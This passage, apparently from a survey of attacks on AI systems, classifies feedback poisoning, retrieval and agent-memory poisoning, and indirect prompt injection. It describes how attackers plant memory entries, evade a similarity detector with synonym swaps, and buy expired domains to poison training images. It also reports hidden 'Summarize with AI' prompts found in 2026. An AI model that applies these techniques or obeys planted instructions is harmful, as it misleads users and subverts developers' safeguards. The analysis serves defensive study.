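Whether stored data counts as part of f matters least for user feedback. Suppose a group of users gives high ratings to bad answers for a month. If the company uses the ratings only to train its next model, they have no effect on the current one, whether or not f includes the log of ratings, and the attack is causative with respect to the next model. But if the company also saves highly rated answers and shows them to the current model as examples, false ratings change its answers at once. The attack is then causative from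 the first day if f includes the saved answers, and only from the next training run if f means the weights.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Suppose an attacker adds a page to the collection with false bank details for one of a company's suppliers. Everyone who asks the assistant how to pay that supplier may get the wrong answer. This attack looks causative in its effects because it changes the answers other people get, whereas a spammer without training access could never change how a spam filter treated other people's mail.

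Other features fit the exploratory label better. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, and the company can end it by deleting the page, if it can find it, whereas undoing the effect of poisoned training data on the weights usually requires more training. The attacker can also test the finished model before writing the page, and so can have a lasting influence without predicting what training will produce.

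### A game about memory

Some AI agents save notes from one conversation and retrieve them in later ones. An attacker who gets a false note into this memory may influence the agent long afterwards. The Stackelberg game in *MEMSAD* has these steps:

1. The defender commits to a rule for rejecting suspicious entries.
2. The attacker, who knows the rule, plants up to n entries.
3. A user asks a question, and the agent retrieves the k entries closest to it in meaning.
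4. The attack succeeds if a planted entry is among them and the agent acts on it.

The defender is also penalized for rejecting harmless entries, so the game isn't zero-sum. An attacker with write access can plant entries containing any text, while one with query access can plant only what the agent would save by itself after ordinary questions. The weakest attacker gets one interaction and has to choose the text in advance.

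The experiments used a memory of 1,000 harmless entries, a retrieval depth of five and one attack from the literature for each kind of access. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, followed a planted entry that it had retrieved:

| Access | Entries planted | Questions that retrieve a planted entry | Retrieved entries the model follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 5 | 100% | 20% |
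| Query | 10 | 14% | 0% |
| Single interaction | 15 | 7% | 0% |

The bottom row doesn't match the formal definition, which allows that attacker only one entry. When the agent could use tools, it followed the write-access attack's instructions 48 per cent of the time.

The write-access attack also needs a trigger in the user's question. Without one, the planted entries were retrieved for only 25 per cent of questions. The attacker therefore has to control both the memory and part of the later input, as someone who plants a backdoor during training has to supply the trigger afterwards. If f means the weights alone, the attack is a backdoor that involves no training data.

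*MEMSAD* places memory poisoning at inference time, when a trained model is in use, but stresses that it persists, unlike an ordinary planted instruction that has to be present in each conversation. After n questions, the chance that at least one of them has retrieved a planted entry is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of questions that retrieve one. For the query-access attack, p is 0.14, and the chance passes 90 per cent at the sixteenth question.

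That figure probably overstates the danger. The formula treats questions as independent, but a user who keeps asking about the same few subjects may retrieve the planted entry every time or never. Retrieving an entry also doesn't necessarily cause harm, since GPT-4o-mini followed none of this attack's entries.

The order of play resembles that of the causative game, with the rule for accepting entries replacing H. The defences also resemble those for training data. *MEMSAD*'s detector rejects entries that are too similar to users' questions, because a planted entry must be similar to them to be retrieved. An attacker who knew the rule got 80 to 100 per cent of the planted entries past it by replacing four or five words with synonyms, with no loss in retrieval.

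How a product saves its notes can matter more than the detector. In one commercial memory system, a language model rewrites each note before saving it, and the write-access attack never worked against that system.

Agents that share a memory can also spread poisoned entries themselves, much as a retrained filter helps select its own training data. In a simulation with 20 agents that sometimes saved what they retrieved, five planted entries reached 90 per cent of the agents within 14 steps.

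### Where NIST draws the line

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks on generative systems into training-stage and deployment-stage attacks. They list "training data control" and "resource control" as separate capabilities. An attacker with resource control can change documents or web pages that the model will read while in use. Because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, a sentence in a document can work as a command. This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection.

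The three cases come out as follows:

| What the attacker writes | f is the weights | f is the weights plus the store | NIST category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback for later training | Causative for the next model | Causative for the next model | Data poisoning |
| A page in a retrieval store | Exploratory | Causative | Indirect prompt injection |
| An entry in an agent's memory | Exploratory | Causative | None of its own |

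The NIST categories match the column where f means the weights, even though Vassilev and colleagues call the retrieval attack "knowledge base poisoning". They mention memory only as a feature that agents may have, but memory poisoning would presumably also count as prompt injection, since the planted text reaches the model while it is in use.

"Stage" in this taxonomy has to depend on where the attacker's data ends up, not just on when the attacker acts. False ratings come from users of a finished product, but they count as a training-stage attack because they become training data.

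Attackers with resource control can also attack availability without access to training, a kind of attack that the Berkeley group rarely found. For example, they can plant a page with instructions for the model not to use its search tool, or to perform a long task before it answers.

### How easily can attackers get access?

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do this. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some addresses are on domains that have expired. Anyone can buy such a domain and replace the pictures for everyone who downloads the collection afterwards.

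At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought enough domains to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The buyer can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of the data. Replacing 1,000 images made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of their tests. A similar attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in making an image generator's safety filter treat a harmless picture as obscene.

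Text collections have a different weakness. Many take Wikipedia articles from official snapshots, which start on fixed days and copy the articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can edit an article minutes before the snapshot copies it. Moderators will probably revert the edit soon afterwards, but the snapshot will still contain it.

So access is cheap, and an attacker may need only a few hundred documents, since 250 were enough in the pretraining experiments. Yet Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the domain attack on the two collections they checked. The one domain that fitted the pattern was serving advertisements. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the ten collections in the study added integrity checks, which compare each download with a fingerprint of the original. Three large collections published later had no such checks.

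### Which attacks actually happen?

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. They list three documented targets: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in less than a day in 2016; Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to mislead with millions of e-mails; and the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what users sent them.

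The cases from 2026 mostly involve text that a model reads while in use. Microsoft (2026) described companies that put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt that tells it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts and don't show how often an assistant saved the instruction.

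Microsoft labels these attacks with two codes from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, one for memory poisoning and one for prompt injection. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* mentions only the code for memory poisoning, and notes that saved entries can affect later, unrelated conversations. Practitioners have evidently run into the same classification problem. The companies are also a real example of several attackers with separate aims, and some may be competing for the same recommendation.

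Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for planted instructions. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers looked for known patterns and used a language model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance for AI systems and some malicious attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, with no sign of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

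A search for known patterns will miss new ones, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. The growth figure also does not show how many of the attacks worked. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research had demonstrated such attacks in controlled settings. Evidence about their use on the open web is still new.

Planted instructions seem to be more common than poisoned training sets, which makes sense because they take effect as soon as an assistant reads them, and the attacker can check the result the same day. But the comparison is biased, because anyone can search the web for planted instructions, while few people can inspect a commercial model's training data. A good backdoor would also remain undetected until someone used the trigger.

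Some planted pages may belong in both categories. Google found planted instructions on pages in Common Crawl, a standard source of pretraining text. Such an instruction could mislead an agent that visits the page today and also become training data for a future model.

### One axis or a list?

The influence axis can handle all of these cases once the analyst says what f includes. The argument for it assumes only a procedure that turns data into f, so it applies whether the data ends up in weights or in a database. If f includes the memory, planting an entry is a causative attack. A company can also use this axis to assess each product by asking whether an outsider can change how it treats somebody else.

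For an assistant with web search, memory and feedback, however, the answer is nearly always yes. Almost every attack in this section is causative under the wide definition of f, while nearly all the incidents from 2026 are exploratory under the narrow one. Under either definition, most of the cases a company cares about fall into the same category.

A list of what each attacker can write, and when, separates them better:

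| Attacker | Can write | When | How the defender can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of an expired domain | Images in a training set | Before a developer downloads it | Retrain on clean data |
| Crowd worker | Preference pairs | Before preference training | Retrain, or hope that later stages suppress it |
| Author of a web page | Text for training or retrieval | At any time | Block the page, and perhaps retrain |
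| Company with a hidden prompt | An entry in one user's memory | When the user clicks | Delete the entry |

The main result behind the axis still holds for the list. If one attacker can write everything that another can, at the same times, and there is no penalty for unused access, the first can do at least as much damage against the same defender. The two Berkeley games are the simplest case of this.

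Many pairs of attackers can't be ranked this way, because each can write something the other can't. For example, one may supply fine-tuning data and the other preference data. It took an experiment to show that poisoning 4 per cent of the refusals achieves nothing after clean DPO, while poisoning 1.5 per cent of the preference pairs nearly always works. A list is also harder to keep up to date than a single label, because it needs a new row when a company adds a memory to its assistant, even if nobody has retrained the model.
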